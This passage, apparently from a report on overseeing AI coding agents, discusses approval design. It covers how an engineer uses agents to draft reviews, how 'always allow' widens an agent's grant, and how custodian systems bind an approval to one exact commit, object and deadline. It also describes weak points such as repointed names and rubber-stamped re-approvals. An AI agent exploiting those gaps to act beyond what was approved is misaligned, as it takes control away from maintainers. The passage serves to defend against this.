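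Manji asked the company's two other engineers how they reviewed code. One usually read "a good part of the diff, but not every line" (a diff is the list of changed lines). This engineer had agents read the code and draft the review, then checked their findings and decided whether to approve. The engineer still makes a real decision, but may miss whatever the agents missed. When an AI reviewer approves on its own, no person makes that decision. This seems acceptable for the kind of change that RADAR selects, but much less so for an outsider's change to a workflow.

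Asking people for approval less often gives them more time to consider each request. Zhou and Zhang describe Janus, a system that first applies the user's standing rules and passes only the remaining calls to an assistant that can consult the user. But a standing rule also applies to cases the user never considered. Zhou and Zhang distinguish a *grant*, which gives an agent part of the user's authority for a task, from an *approval*, which confirms a sensitive operation or widens the grant. Someone who answers a prompt with "always allow" may think they are approving one operation when they are widening the grant.

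### Approving one exact operation

A system can make sure that an approval covers only what the person saw. In SUDP, another design that Zhou and Zhang describe, the user approves a standardised description of an operation. A custodian program holds the credentials and carries out only the operation that matches. For pull request 12 on the example repository, such a system could work like this:

1. The merge bot, which has no credential for merging, asks to merge the pull request.
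2. Ordinary code writes the description: merge pull request 12, at commit 7c1e, into the main branch, before 10:30.
3. The maintainer approves the description through a channel that no agent can use.
4. The custodian compares the bot's command with the description and checks the time.
5. If everything matches, the custodian merges that commit.

The custodian would therefore refuse to merge a later version of pull request 12, or any other pull request. SLSA similarly requires approval from human review to cover the final version, and limits that approval to a particular destination, such as one branch of one repository.

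The description should identify the actual object as well as its name. If a user approves deleting a folder called "old-logs", and someone then points that name at the project's releases, the approval should no longer be valid. Zhou and Zhang describe a system, ZTAC, that finds the object behind a name before deciding, then checks at the time of use that the operation reaches the same object. Approvals for delayed actions also need an expiry date or a fresh check, because other circumstances can change. For example, a message that a user approved on Monday may be wrong by Wednesday if the recipient has left the company.

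Tying each approval to an exact version of a pull request creates extra work. Between 28 September and 16 October, GitHub cancelled 106 approvals at Bashi AI because somebody had changed the pull request after it was approved. In 29 of those cases, the new commit only brought the branch up to date with the main branch. One engineer described approving an unchanged diff again as "close to zero effort", which suggests that these repeat approvals add little protection and may encourage the habit of approving without looking. Software could compare the old and new diffs and ask the reviewer again only if they differ. It would still have to rerun the tests, because the same change can behave differently when the code around it changes.

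The approval must also record any conditions. The same engineer approved two pull requests on the condition that somebody first fix a particular figure. GitHub recorded both as ordinary approvals, and both were merged without the fix. Manji advises requesting changes in such cases, which signals the platform to hold the merge.

Exact wording does not help someone who can't judge the operation. "Merge commit 7c1e" identifies the code precisely but doesn't show whether the code works. Both of Manji's engineers said their reviews were most useful when they tested a change against something outside the diff. In one case, an agent's change had passed the automated check, but a test failed three of the five times the engineer ran it.
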